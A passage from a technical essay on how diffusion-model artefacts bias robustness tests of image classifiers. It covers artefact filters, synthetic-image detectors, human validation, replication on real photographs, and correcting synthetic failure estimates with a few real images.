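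The paper also tested an object detector for road scenes. It reports that GIFTbench mainly degraded the images until the detector no longer worked reliably. A tester who counted those failures would mistake the effects of image damage for a weakness in how the detector handles traffic.

HyNeA's better scores don't rule out a subtler version of the same problem. Its loss rewards any change that alters the pixels only slightly but has a large effect on the classifier. This is almost the same goal as in adversarial attacks, which add faint patterns designed to change a network's answer. HyNeA has less freedom than an attack on raw pixels because every change must pass through the diffusion model, and an MS-SSIM of 0.76 means that its changes are usually more than a faint pattern. But people who find an image realistic can't tell which of the changes altered the classifier's answer. A mild low-pass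 filter, with the precautions described earlier, would be a simple way to check whether the failure depended on fine detail.

Testers who use faster searches will also collect more artefacts, because these searches made larger adjustments at each step and produced visibly worse images. The slowest searches took up to 20 minutes per image.

### Measuring a rate on fresh images

Testers can search for failures without keeping the failed images as evidence. Wiles and colleagues used failures to form hypotheses. They generated images of a class from a plain prompt, recorded how often a ResNet-50 failed, and had a captioning model describe the failures. They then generated new images from each description and measured the failure rate again.

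Testing on fresh images removes the selection for artefacts. Suppose the classifier gets an image of a dog on a flowery lawn wrong because the muzzle is malformed. The description mentions the lawn and the flowers but probably not the muzzle. Most of the new dogs will have normal muzzles, so the failure rate returns to its usual level and the tester drops the hypothesis. If the flowers had caused the error instead, the rate would stay high.

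| Prompt | Any serious error | One particular error |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | 0.48% | 0.0014% (bee) |
| A fly on a flower | 4.11% | 0.72% (bee) |
| A crayfish | 0.93% | 0.00047% (chain-link fence) |
| A crayfish in a net | 6.31% | 1.73% (chain-link fence) |

Choosing the description with the highest failure rate may select one whose rate was high only by chance. Wiles and colleagues therefore repeated the fly and crayfish measurements ten times, and both differences were far larger than chance would explain.

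Fresh images remove artefacts that occur by accident, but not those that the description makes more likely. A net's fine, regular mesh may be harder to draw than a plain background, and the generator may leave out the crayfish or hide it behind the net. Wiles and colleagues show a case in which a prompt for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon produced the lemon but no visible saltshaker. Their 1.45% rate of wrong objects comes from simple prompts and may be too low for prompts like these. To use the crayfish result with confidence, a tester would need people to look at a random sample of the images with nets, including those that the classifier got right, and count how many show a well-formed crayfish.

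## Can a detector remove the images that are spoiled by artefacts?

People can spot a missing crayfish or a melted handle, but inspecting thousands of pictures takes a long time, so testers would like a program to discard the spoiled ones. In the earlier invented example, 200 of 10,000 images had a harmful artefact and accounted for 120 of the 414 failures. If a filter removed 90% of those 200 images and a random 10% of the others, about 277 failures would remain, 12 of them involving the artefact. The artefact's share of the failures would fall from 29% to 4%.

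That result assumes that the filter discards good images at random. The filter removes 980 good images along with 180 bad ones. If it tends to discard difficult images, the 980 could include most of the 294 failures unrelated to the artefact, and the classifier would look better than it is.

Testers can choose from four kinds of filter:

| Filter | What its score measures |
|---|---|
| Real-versus-synthetic detector | How much an image resembles generated images rather than photographs |
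| Visible-artefact model | Which pixels belong to a malformed part |
| Out-of-distribution score | How unfamiliar an image is to a particular classifier |
| Class check | Whether the image still shows the labelled object |

None of these scores measures whether an artefact changed the classifier's answer.

### Detectors of generated images

A real-versus-synthetic detector gives each image a score and labels it synthetic if the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest detectors, such as Mandelli and colleagues' fixed formula for spectral peaks, measure one known mark. Before measuring the peaks, the formula applies a Laplacian of Gaussian, a filter that keeps edges and fine detail and removes smooth areas.

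Reconstruction detectors pass an image through an autoencoder, or invert and regenerate it, and measure how much it changes. An image from a similar generator usually changes less than a photograph does. Other detectors learn the difference between generated images and photographs from examples, and are often small classifiers trained on CLIP's representation of each image. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) review all of these types in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* and warn that detectors built on broad visual features can end up relying on content or style, if either happens to predict the label in the training data.

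A detector that measures how much an image changes in reconstruction can rank images by how busy they are rather than by their artefacts. A blank wall changes little, even in a real photograph, while a crowded kitchen changes more. Because the detector treats a small change as a sign that an image is synthetic, a tester who kept the images that seemed least synthetic would tend to keep the busiest ones, which would distort any test of cluttered backgrounds.

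A more basic problem is that a good detector rejects almost every synthetic image. The best one in *GenSyn10*, a Swin-Base network, detected 99.93% of the synthetic test images from generators it had trained on, so at that rate, using it as a filter would leave about seven images from a test set of 10,000.

The tester could raise the threshold to keep, for example, the 80% of images with the lowest scores. But training teaches a detector to separate synthetic images from photographs, not to rank the synthetic images usefully. Researchers usually summarise a detector's ranking by its AUC, the probability that a random synthetic image scores higher than a random photograph. A detector can have a perfect AUC of 1 even if it ranks the synthetic images arbitrarily.

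An image can also be recognisably synthetic without being harmful. In their tests of detectors, Mandelli and colleagues count a photograph as synthetic even if it has only been through a generator's processing. Yet the null edits in *LANCE*, which include a pass through an autoencoder, lower the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers by at most 0.35 points.

Conversely, it is easy to lower a detector's score without repairing the image. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) tested detectors on images that had been JPEG-compressed, had noise added, or been halved in size and enlarged again. Most detectors still recognised photographs as real, but they also accepted many generated images. *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) found that blur and compression made three detectors less reliable on images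 from 20 generators, and attributed this to the loss of low-level artefacts. If those artefacts caused the classifier's failures, compression might help. But it could also let an image of a ladle with a melted handle pass the filter without repairing the handle.

### An unfamiliar generator

Detectors are also less reliable on images from generators they were not trained on. Khan and colleagues measured this with the same 17 networks they had used as classifiers. They replaced each network's ten-class output with two classes, real and synthetic, and trained it on CIFAR-10 photographs and images from *GenSyn10*'s three generators. They tested it on new images from those three generators and on 10,000 images from an unseen generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They used the same prompt templates and shrank the images in the same way, so the generator was the main difference.

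All 17 detectors exceeded 97% accuracy on the known generators. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, their accuracy fell by 3.80 to 18.15 points. The table shows six of the detectors.

| Detector | Accuracy, known generators | Accuracy, new generator | Drop in points | New generator's images detected | AUC, new generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 99.88% | 96.08% | 3.80 | 92.27% | 0.998 |
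| InceptionV3 | 99.31% | 95.36% | 3.95 | 91.80% | 0.995 |
| Swin-Base | 99.94% | 95.54% | 4.40 | 91.12% | 0.997 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.59% | 89.85% | 9.74 | 80.17% | 0.984 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.07% | 86.62% | 12.45 | 73.28% | 0.993 |
| ConvNeXtV2-Base | 97.34% | 79.19% | 18.15 | 58.38% | 0.999 |

The whole decline in accuracy comes from synthetic images that the detectors accepted as real. The detectors' ranking of images worsened much less, with an AUC of at least 0.98 in every case. ConvNeXtV2-Base had the largest drop in accuracy but also the highest AUC, so it still gave nearly every synthetic image a higher score than nearly every photograph. Its threshold was too high. It wrongly flagged only about one photograph in 10,000, and a lower threshold would have caught far more synthetic images while wrongly flagging few additional photographs. Jia and colleagues find the same pattern in other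 comparisons of detectors.

A tester who has samples from the new generator can correct the detector's threshold. Without that correction, filtering can keep a larger share of the worse images because their generator is new to the detector. ConvNeXtV2-Base would keep about 5% of the images from the known generators and 42% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Khan and colleagues had left that generator out of their main dataset partly because its images were of lower quality.

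Khan and colleagues credit transformers with better transfer to new generators, but the evidence is mixed. InceptionV3, an older CNN, lost almost as little accuracy as the best transformer. The experiment also used only one new generator, and shrinking the images had already removed most of their fine marks.

A change of subject can lower a detector's accuracy as much as a change of generator. In one comparison that Jia and colleagues compile, a detector called SAFE was 88.4% accurate on images from unfamiliar generators but only 58.6% accurate on unfamiliar kinds of content. For another detector, AIDE, the figures were 90.8% and 67.0%. In robustness tests, the shift being tested is itself a change of content, so a detector trained mostly on images of clear weather may give snowy pictures different scores because of the snow.

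The choice of photographs also affects how good a detector looks. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares each of 33 generators with five collections of photographs separately, because pooling the collections could hide a detector's sensitivity to one of them. It also applies any blur or compression equally to the real and synthetic images. Someone testing an ImageNet classifier should set the detector's threshold on ImageNet photographs that have been resized and compressed in the same way as the synthetic images.

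### Marking visible defects

A model that marks visible artefacts comes closer to what a tester needs, because it detects malformed parts rather than whether an image is synthetic. The detector in *DiffDoctor* gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong to an artefact. Training minimises the average squared difference between the map of these numbers and a reference map of the same image. The detector covers distorted shapes, unreasonable content such as extra limbs, and watermarks. It does not cover invisible artefacts or faults that take reasoning to recognise, such as an object that floats without support.

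Early versions of such detectors learned to mark every hand, including correct ones, because hands in the training images were nearly always deformed. *DiffDoctor* added real photographs as examples without artefacts, then about 2,000 difficult generated images labelled by people, and finally enough images labelled by the detector itself to bring the total to over a million. The mean squared error on its benchmark of 771 images fell from 1.60% to 0.34%. Anyone filtering animal or household pictures should check for similar shortcuts, because a detector that marks every bicycle wheel would remove pictures of bicycles even when the wheels were correct.

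*DiffDoctor* counts an image as flawed if any value in the map exceeds 0.5. By this rule, about 83% of images from FLUX.1 Schnell had an artefact, compared with 55% from the older SDXL. The prompts were deliberately difficult and mostly involved people, animals and written words, so the rates would probably be lower for simple pictures of objects. Still, a tester who applied the rule to images from difficult prompts could lose most of them, many for a small flaw far from the labelled object.

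The scores also became less trustworthy once the team optimised against them. Retraining FLUX.1 Schnell to lower the detector's values cut the share of flagged images from 83% to 22%. But when 24 people compared images from before and after, they chose the retrained version as having fewer artefacts in only 64% of cases. The two figures measure different things, but people saw an improvement much less consistently than the detector's scores would suggest. A tester who generates many versions of each picture and keeps the one with the best score runs the same risk to a lesser degree.

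A general score for attractiveness cannot replace an artefact detector either. When the team retrained SDXL to score higher on a model of human preferences, the share of images with a detected artefact rose from 55% to 81%.

The training data for these models is uneven. *LEGION* (2025) provides 12,236 synthetic images with 26,566 marked artefacts, but 89% of the artefacts are structural, and the rest are distortions or violations of physics. A vision-language model removed blurred images, cartoons and images with conspicuous synthetic patterns before the labelling. A detector trained on this collection would have few examples of impossible shadows or the crudest failures to learn from.

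The main advantage of a pixel map is that it shows where the artefacts are. If the classifier mislabels a kettle and the only marked pixels are on the hand of a person in the background, the artefact is a less likely cause than if they cover the spout. The tester could also repaint the marked region and run the classifier again. However, *DiffDoctor* found that repainting often left unnatural borders or new defects, so a changed answer would not prove that the original defect had caused the failure.

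### Out-of-distribution scores

An out-of-distribution score estimates how far an image lies from the kind a classifier trained on. One common choice, the Energy score, uses the classifier's raw score *f* for each class:

familiarity = log(exp(*f*₁) + exp(*f*₂) + … + exp(*f*ₙ))

If three classes score 10, 2 and 1, the result is about 10.0. If they score 3, 2 and 1, it is about 3.4, so the image counts as less familiar. GradNorm, another such score, measures how much the classifier's probabilities differ from an even spread over all classes, then calculates how strongly that difference depends on the classifier's weights. The dependence tends to be stronger for familiar images.

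Li and colleagues used both scores in *ImageNet-E* to compare whole collections. They plotted the scores of their edited photographs beside those of ImageNet and several other altered datasets, and the edited photographs overlapped most with ImageNet. Their photographs with random new backgrounds had an FID of 15.57, against 34.99 for ImageNet-9, an older dataset that pastes objects onto other backgrounds. This is good evidence that their editor did less damage than cutting and pasting. It doesn't rule out an effect on accuracy, since the null edit still lowered the accuracy of several classifiers by about 2 points.

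Li and colleagues did not use the scores to discard individual images, and there is a good reason not to. Both scores come from a classifier's own response, and the classifier is likely to misclassify an image for which every class scores low, whatever caused the low scores. If a tester discards the fifth of the images least familiar to the classifier under test, accuracy will usually rise even if none of the images had an artefact.

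Scores from a different classifier reduce this circularity but do not remove it, because the same images tend to be difficult for different classifiers. The shift adds to the problem, because a filter that rejects unfamiliar images will also reject those that the tester made unfamiliar on purpose, such as a backpack in a wheat field.

### How a class check can hide a weakness

A class check removes out-of-class images but does not check for artefacts. *CNS-Bench* shows that even this more limited filter can bias a result. It compared two automatic filters with human judgements of images that a slider had made snowier or more like a cartoon.

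The first filter uses CLIP to compare each image with the text "A picture of a fox", or whichever class applies. It turns the image and the text into two lists of numbers, measures how closely they point in the same direction, and rejects the image if the match is too weak. The second filter combines four checks and rejects an image if at least two of them fail:

1. CLIP's match between the image and the class name.
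2. CLIP's match between the image and the class name with the shift, such as "A picture of a fox in snow".
3. The similarity between CLIP's representations of the image and of its unshifted version.
4. The same similarity according to DINOv2.

The *CNS-Bench* team avoided models trained on ImageNet because a filter that shares the tested classifiers' training could share their mistakes.

To test the filters, the team needed images with known labels. They generated 24,000 images and removed those whose unshifted version was already doubtful, which left 17,796. They accepted 15,059 of these automatically because classifiers recognised them and CLIP found a good match. Two graduate students labelled each of the remaining 2,737 images as showing the class, partly showing it or not showing it, and were told not to judge whether the images looked realistic. The students accepted 1,116 of these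 images.

| Filter | Out-of-class images removed | Good images removed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text match | 90% | 36% | 65% |
| Combined | 88% | 12% | 88% |

The filters catch about the same number of bad images but differ greatly in how many good images they remove. If these rates apply to all 17,796 images, the CLIP filter would discard about 5,800 good images to remove about 1,460 bad ones, while the combined filter would discard about 1,900 good images to remove nearly as many bad ones.

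Many of the good images that CLIP discarded were hard to classify. A fox half covered in snow, for example, is harder to recognise than a fox in plain view, and it also matches "A picture of a fox" less well. Removing such images leaves the easier ones, so ResNet-50's accuracy appeared to fall less under the shift than it did on the images that people had approved. The combined filter gave a drop much closer to the one on the human-approved images. The paper plots the three curves without listing their values, so the exact size of the bias is hard to determine.

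Leaving out the filter would cause the opposite error. According to the human labels, only 0.4% of images had lost their class at a slider strength of 0.5, compared with 29% at 2.5. A classifier that was right about every one of those images would still appear to get much worse as the snow increased.

*CNS-Bench* also evaluated classifiers only on scenes that passed the filter at every strength. Using the same scenes throughout makes the comparison fairer, but a scene that remains recognisable under the heaviest snow may also be easier than average under light snow. The filter's labelled data covered only two of the benchmark's 14 shifts, snow and cartoon style. But in a separate check of 300 images from the finished benchmark, people found three that did not show their class, so the filter seems to have worked reasonably well on the other shifts too.

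Neither version of the filter was meant to find artefacts. Two of the combined filter's checks compare an image with its unshifted version, which came from the same generator. If both have the same waxy fur or spectral peaks, those artefacts hardly affect the comparison.

### What human approval covers

People are better than CLIP at judging whether an image still shows a fox, and some testers have also taken human approval as evidence that an image is free of artefacts. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that, like *LANCE*, uses a language model to change details in a photograph's caption, such as colour or weather. A diffusion model then draws a new image from the altered caption, with an add-on called ControlNet that makes it follow the edges in the original. In one example, a yellow bird on a twig becomes a blue one.

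Five crowd workers judged each of 300 randomly chosen images, and 299 (99.7%) kept their label. In a second sample of 100 images that a ResNet-18 had misclassified, 82.7% were valid.

These two figures are hard to reconcile. ResNet-18 failed on 53.29% of all the generated images. If 17.3% of those failures were invalid, then at least 9% of all the images were invalid, and the random sample should have contained about 28 bad images instead of one. Selecting the failures cannot explain the difference, because when more than half of the images fail, selection can at most roughly double the share of bad ones. The surveys used two types of question, which may explain the difference. Quoting the 99.7% alone could therefore mislead, especially for a collection of failures.

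Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar synthetic characteristics might make classifiers do worse on these images. They reply that people agreed on the labels, which suggests that many of the failures reflect real weaknesses. Agreement does make it less likely that classifiers failed because the bird had disappeared or turned into something else. But it is hardly relevant to invisible artefacts, since people would recognise a blue bird with or without a decoder's marks.

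The size of the effect calls for more caution. ResNet-18's error rate was 5.26% on the original images and 53.29% on the generated ones. The first figure is surprisingly low, since *CNS-Bench* lists an error rate of 28.5% for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet's validation photographs. The originals may have been unusually easy, or the scoring may have been more lenient. The published comparison is also between photographs and altered images, so it includes every change ControlNet makes when it redraws a picture. To isolate the effect of redrawing, a tester could generate each image again from its edges and its unaltered caption.

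One result counts against purely random artefacts. The program made five versions of each photograph. The classifier failed on all five for 33% of the photographs and on none for 25%. If failures occurred independently at the average rate, each of these shares would be only a few per cent. Something the five versions have in common, such as the class, the viewpoint or the outline, must therefore affect whether the classifier fails. The generator could still be at fault if it always draws that class badly or if the edges omit an important detail.

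### Comparing failure rates by score

The obvious experiment is to filter a test set by the score of a real-versus-synthetic detector and measure the classifier's accuracy again, but no published study appears to have done this. *CNS-Bench* comes closest, but it filtered images by content.

A more informative design keeps every image and compares failure rates among images with similar scores. The tester runs the detector on the base and shifted images, divides both sets into bands at the same cut-off scores, and calculates the effect of the shift within each band. Because a good detector may give nearly every synthetic image a probability above 0.99, it is better to use its raw score, which spreads the images out. These figures are invented:

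| Detector score | Base images | Failure rate | Snowy images | Failure rate | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,500 | 10% | 500 | 16% | 6 |
| Middle | 1,000 | 15% | 1,000 | 21% | 6 |
| High | 500 | 30% | 1,500 | 36% | 6 |
| All | 3,000 | 15% | 3,000 | 27.7% | 12.7 |

Overall, snow seems to raise the failure rate by 12.7 points, but within each band the increase is only 6 points. The other 6.7 points arise because snowy images more often have high scores, and high-scoring images fail more often even without snow. This would be a good reason to suspect that artefacts account for about half of the apparent effect.

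It would not be proof, because the snow itself may make an image score as more synthetic. If heavier snow both raises the score and hides more of the object, comparing images with equal scores removes part of the real effect of snow, and 6 points is too low. The tester can check for this by running the detector on real photographs. If those with snow score higher than those without, the detector is responding to the weather.

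The opposite error occurs if the detector does not respond to the artefacts that cause the failures. Failure rates would then be similar in every band, and the adjusted effect would stay close to 12.7 points even if artefacts caused half of it. Similar rates are therefore evidence only against an effect of artefacts that the detector can measure. Repeating the comparison with different scores, such as reconstruction error and the number of marked pixels on the object, would cover more kinds of artefact. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2024) examines a similar question for driving software, namely how image-quality metrics correlate with the behaviour of a vehicle detector and a lane-keeping system, and whether fine-tuning the metrics for each task helps.

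Differences between classes can also create a misleading pattern. If the generator's images of flutes have high scores, and flutes are hard to classify anyway, the top band will have a high failure rate that artefacts didn't cause. The tester should compare images within each class that has enough of them, or at least give every class the same weight in every band.

Dividing the images into bands also makes each estimate less precise. Even with the example's 6,000 independent images, the standard error of the rise within a band is about 2 points. If a shift pushes nearly every image into the top band, too few remain in the others to compare, and no adjustment can separate the effect of the shift from the effect of whatever raised the score.

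## Do the failures recur on real photographs or with another generator?

Testing the classifier on real photographs of the shift gives *d*, the accuracy missing from the comparisons so far. If the classifier also mistakes dogs for wolves in real photographs of snow, a diffusion model's artefacts can't be the reason. The evidence is strongest when the classifier makes the same mistake on both synthetic images and photographs, since it can fail on photographs for many other reasons.

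Testers generate images mostly for conditions in which they have few or no real images, so they often cannot check whether a failure recurs on real photographs. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) note that photographs rarely come with labels for weather, viewpoint or background, and that even a large collection may have no example of a rare combination. Their test of minivans allowed for 18,720 combinations of viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. They generated 16 images for each of 1,230 of these, and the same test with real images would have required finding or taking nearly 20,000 photographs.

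### Where real examples come from

Staging photographs, as Vendrow and colleagues did with plates, gives the most control, because the tester can photograph the same plate with and without food, in the same light and from the same angle. But a hundred photographs of three plates on one lawn are evidence only about those plates on that lawn. Some conditions, such as fog on a motorway, also can't be staged at will.

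Searching a large collection is faster and turns up more variety, but the search tool affects which pictures the tester gets. A tool based on CLIP ranks photographs by how well they match the query, so it favours clear, typical views. Knowing the classifier's answers can also bias the person who discards unsuitable results. Some of the photographs may have been in the classifier's training set, which would make the classifier look better than it is. Web searches now return generated images too, so the tester has to check that the results are real photographs.

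Existing labelled sets spare the tester most of this work, but their snowy pictures may come from different cameras, places and websites than their clear ones. Whatever the source, the tester also needs photographs from it without the shift, because a low score in snow could otherwise be due to a difficult source rather than the snow.

### Real and generated weather

*CNS-Bench* includes a direct comparison with OOD-CV, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of object under several difficult conditions, including weather. The team trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's 8,627 training photographs. They then used their sliders to generate the same kinds of object in snow, rain and fog, at strengths up to 3.0. Accuracy stayed near 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and started to fall at 2.0, with fog having the largest effect. It remained higher than on the real weather photographs:

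| Weather in the photograph | Photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3% |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2% |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5% |
| Unclear | 129 | 66.7% |

The paper's explanation is that OOD-CV doesn't isolate the weather. Some objects are partly hidden or cut off by the frame, and the photographs vary in size, noise and general quality.

Alternatively, the generated weather may be too mild. In the main benchmark, people seldom saw a clear shift at low strengths, so the flat start of the curve may mostly reflect images with little weather in them. People usually saw a clear shift at the highest strength, but clearly visible snow can still be much lighter than a real blizzard.

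The photographs with unclear weather weakly support the paper's explanation. CLIP assigned the weather labels and tended to label doubtful cases "unclear". If heavy weather were the main difficulty, the classifier should have done better on these photographs than on the snowy ones, but it did not. However, some of them could show weather that none of the labels covered. The fog result comes from just 24 photographs and has a standard error of about 10 points, so it is only weak evidence on whether real fog is worse than real snow.

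Testing the same classifier on clear-weather photographs from the same sources as the weather photographs would show whether the generated weather is too mild. Its accuracy on all 500 weather photographs was 68.4%. If it scored 75% in clear weather, real weather would lower its accuracy by about 7 points, and most of the difference from the generated images would come from other properties of the photo collection. If it scored 95%, real weather would lower its accuracy by about 27 points, and the generated weather would be too mild.

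Some evidence suggests that generated changes of style resemble real ones. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of benchmark images and ImageNet photographs raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of real drawings, sculptures and other renditions, from 27.34% to 37.57%. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell by 2 points. The network evidently learned something from the generated images that also applies to pictures made by people, but the gain doesn't establish whether the original drops in accuracy were as large as real changes of style would cause.

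### An orange minivan in the snow

Metzen and colleagues looked for real photographs that matched a failure they had found on generated images. Some classifiers mistook a small orange minivan, seen from behind in a snowy forest, for a snowplow. The mistake is understandable, since snowplows are often orange and a rear view hides the plow. Changing only one of these attributes did not mislead a ViT-B/16, but the full combination caused it to classify 300 of 1,000 generated images as snowplows.

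The group then used CLIP to search LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, and picked 16 that fitted the description.

| Classifier | Generated minivans labelled snowplow | Real minivans labelled snowplow |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 25% | 8 of 16 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 1% | 6 of 16 |

The mistake therefore occurs on photographs too, and more often than on the generated images. The difference is large for ConvNeXt-B. Metzen and colleagues reasonably took its success on the generated images as indirect confirmation that those images really showed minivans, but a tester who relied on them alone would have concluded that ConvNeXt-B hardly had this weakness. Even with only 16 photographs, the 95% interval for its failure rate on photographs runs from about 15% to 65%. The paper gives no failure rate for ordinary minivans from LAION-5B, so it is unclear how much of the failure rate on photographs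 is due to the snow, the colour and the viewpoint.

### Flies, crayfish and feather boas

Wiles and colleagues checked their failures on photographs from Google Image Search, using 30 per query. Adding "on flower" to the query raised the number of flies labelled as bees from zero to two, and adding "in net" raised the number of crayfish labelled as chain-link fences from zero to four. Both changes are in the expected direction, but the samples are tiny. If the flower made no difference, both fly mistakes would still fall among the flower pictures about one time in four. The corresponding chance for the net is about one in 18.

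A larger check covered 36 other mistakes, with up to 100 photographs per description and five ResNet-50s trained from different random starts. The mistake occurred on photographs in only six of the 36 cases, and in those six it was more common with the shift than without it. Four of them show how poorly the rates match:

| Shift and mistake | Generated, with shift | Photographs, no shift | Photographs, with shift |
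|---|---|---|---|
| Flying robin labelled hummingbird | 7.35% | 1.10% | 10.31% |
| Orange and white chameleon on a stick labelled agama | 1.01% | 1.70% | 4.35% |
| Lighthouse on a small island labelled submarine | 12.5% | 0.38% | 2.68% |
| Lit lighter labelled candle | 41.67% | 0.65% | 2.63% |

The other 30 mistakes never occurred on photographs, with or without the shift. Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few photographs. That is plausible for rare mistakes, since a mistake with a true rate of 1% has a 37% chance of never occurring in 100 photographs. But it is a poor explanation for the white, fluffy feather boa, which the classifier labelled as a Maltese dog in 41.67% of generated images. That rate may be rough (5 failures in 12 images would give exactly 41.67%), but even a true rate of 10% would almost certainly have produced a failure. Either the search results often didn't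 show a white, fluffy boa, or the mistake depends on how the generator draws one. The photographs were downloaded automatically, so someone would have to look through them to find out.

Even without a shift, the ResNet-50 made serious errors on 8% to 18% of ImageNet's own photographs of Persian cats, flies and crayfish, but on less than 1% of the generated ones. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator produces more typical, conservative pictures. Their method can still find real weaknesses, but its failure rates are not estimates of the rates on real photographs.

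### Rankings, drops and individual images

A tester who only has to choose between classifiers doesn't need accurate failure rates, as long as the generated images rank the classifiers correctly. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) tested this with 40 models for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as road or car to every pixel. The models were trained only on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. The researchers generated new street scenes from the label maps of Cityscapes photographs, adding words such as "in snow" to the prompt. They scored each model by the overlap between its predicted regions and the true ones, then correlated the models' scores on generated images with their scores on real photographs of the same condition.

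| Source of test images | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| SDXL | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| GAN trained on real examples of the condition | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | – | – |
| Physics-based fog simulator | – | – | – | 0.82 | – |

These correlations are high, but they should be compared with a baseline, because a model that does well on ordinary photographs often does well in bad weather too. For fog, the unaltered Cityscapes photographs already gave a correlation of 0.78, so the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 added nothing. For night scenes, the generated images gave a correlation more than double that of the ordinary photographs. Generated images were therefore most useful for the conditions least like the training data.

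As with the error rates on recreated photographs, a high correlation doesn't mean that the scores or the drops are the right size. It can also hide disagreement about particular classes. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the correlation for cars was between 0.61 and 0.78 in every condition, but it was 0.03 for walls in fog and −0.16 for bicycles in India. Loiseau and colleagues note that bicycles are rare in the Indian photographs, so the bicycle figure may be mostly noise. Still, anyone choosing a model for its handling of bicycles would need better evidence than the overall ranking.

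Test images can also rank models well without being realistic. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared segmentation models on real bad-weather photographs and on ordinary photographs with simple computed effects, which involve no diffusion model. It found a high correlation in mean performance. Loiseau and colleagues rated such effects less highly, because computed fog gave a correlation of only 0.70, lower than the untouched photographs gave.

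*Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* tested three skin-cancer classifiers on generated lesions and on a real collection, MILK10K. Each classifier's detection rates varied across patient attributes in similar patterns on both sets. Generated images can therefore help researchers decide which patient groups to study further, but the differences between groups may not be similar in size on real images.

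Agreement on individual images is the hardest to establish, because it requires a generated counterpart for each photograph. In a conference talk, *Is Generated Images Suitable for Weakness Detection?*, Yokoyama and Ishikawa (2025) use an image-to-image model to reproduce existing test data, then examine whether the reproductions are effective at detecting weaknesses. Because the original data are available for comparison, this design can reveal both false alarms and real weaknesses that the generated images miss. The published abstract gives no results.

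With pairs like these, a tester can calculate error consistency, a measure that Wiles and colleagues used to compare the mistakes of different models:

consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The classifier in the earlier example is right on 80% of photographs and 80% of copies, so the outcomes would match in 68% of pairs even if its mistakes on the two were unrelated. If the outcomes match in 84% of pairs, the consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or 0.5. The copies then predict individual failures much better than chance, but many failures still occur on only one image of a pair.

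### Trying another generator

When no photographs are available, a tester can at least repeat the test with a different generator. Wiles and colleagues found their failures with Imagen, which denoises pixels instead of latents, and repeated two of them with 30 images per prompt from DALL·E 2 and from Stable Diffusion. When the prompt put a fly on a flower, the number of flies labelled as bees rose from 0 to 9 with DALL·E 2, but failures on flies rose only from 1 to 2 with Stable Diffusion. Adding a net to the crayfish prompt increased failures with both generators. They rose from 4 to 16 with Stable Diffusion, and the classifier labelled 4 of DALL·E 2's crayfish as fences, compared with none without the net. Stable Diffusion's decoder can't be responsible for a failure that also occurs with Imagen, so the result for nets is fairly good evidence against the decoder as the cause.

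Different generators can still share artefacts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux 1.1 Pro both leave the 16-pixel pattern described earlier, although they come from different companies. Two fine-tuned versions of one model hardly count as separate generators, because they usually share a decoder and most of their weights. A GAN is a better choice for the second generator, and a physics-based simulator is better still, because its errors come from simplified equations instead of a learned decoder. However, Loiseau and colleagues note that building a simulator requires a detailed understanding of each new condition.

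Using a second generator with a different architecture doesn't help if both generators learned from similar web images. Wiles and colleagues found that 9% of their generated crayfish images showed a blue crayfish, although only about one crayfish in 10,000 is estimated to turn blue. People probably photograph and post blue crayfish much more often than others. Another generator trained on web images could easily repeat the error, so a classifier's failure on blue crayfish would seem common with either generator.

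A failed replication is ambiguous too, since the second generator may be worse at drawing the requested scene. Metzen and colleagues showed this by altering a classifier that distinguishes cars from trucks so that it tended to label cars with a chosen colour, background and body type as trucks. They then checked how highly their search ranked that combination among 100 possibilities. The search worked much better with Stable Diffusion 1.5 than with the newer versions 2.0 and 2.1, which the group attributes to version 1.5 following prompts more faithfully. Visible quality mattered much less, and the search worked well even with five denoising steps, which gave considerably worse images.

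Testing on a second set of images sometimes shows that the first was unusual. *Data Safety* (2026) tested several classifiers on real images and on two generated sets, CIFAKE1 and CIFAKE2. Scores on CIFAKE2 followed much the same trend as those on the real images, but scores on CIFAKE1 were lower for many classes. All the models tended to mistake CIFAKE1's frogs for birds and cats. This problem was much less serious in the other two sets, but a tester who had only CIFAKE1 might have collected frog photographs to fix it.

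### Correcting a synthetic estimate with a few photographs

A few photographs may be too few to measure a failure rate accurately, but they can correct an estimate from many generated images. The statistical method is called prediction-powered inference. Suppose that a tester has a long list of descriptions of snowy scenes and can photograph only some of them. For each scene, *Z* is 1 if the classifier fails on the photograph and 0 if it doesn't, and *g* is the same for a generated image of the scene. There are *L* scenes with both images and *U* further scenes with only a generated one. In the form given by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is

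*λ* × (average of *g* over the *U* scenes) + average of (*Z* − *λ* × *g*) over the *L* scenes

The first term is the failure rate on generated images, scaled by a weight *λ*. The second corrects it using the photographed scenes. On average, the two terms containing *g* cancel, which leaves the true failure rate on photographs. This holds for any fixed *λ*, however misleading the generated images are.

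In this invented example, the tester photographs 100 scenes:

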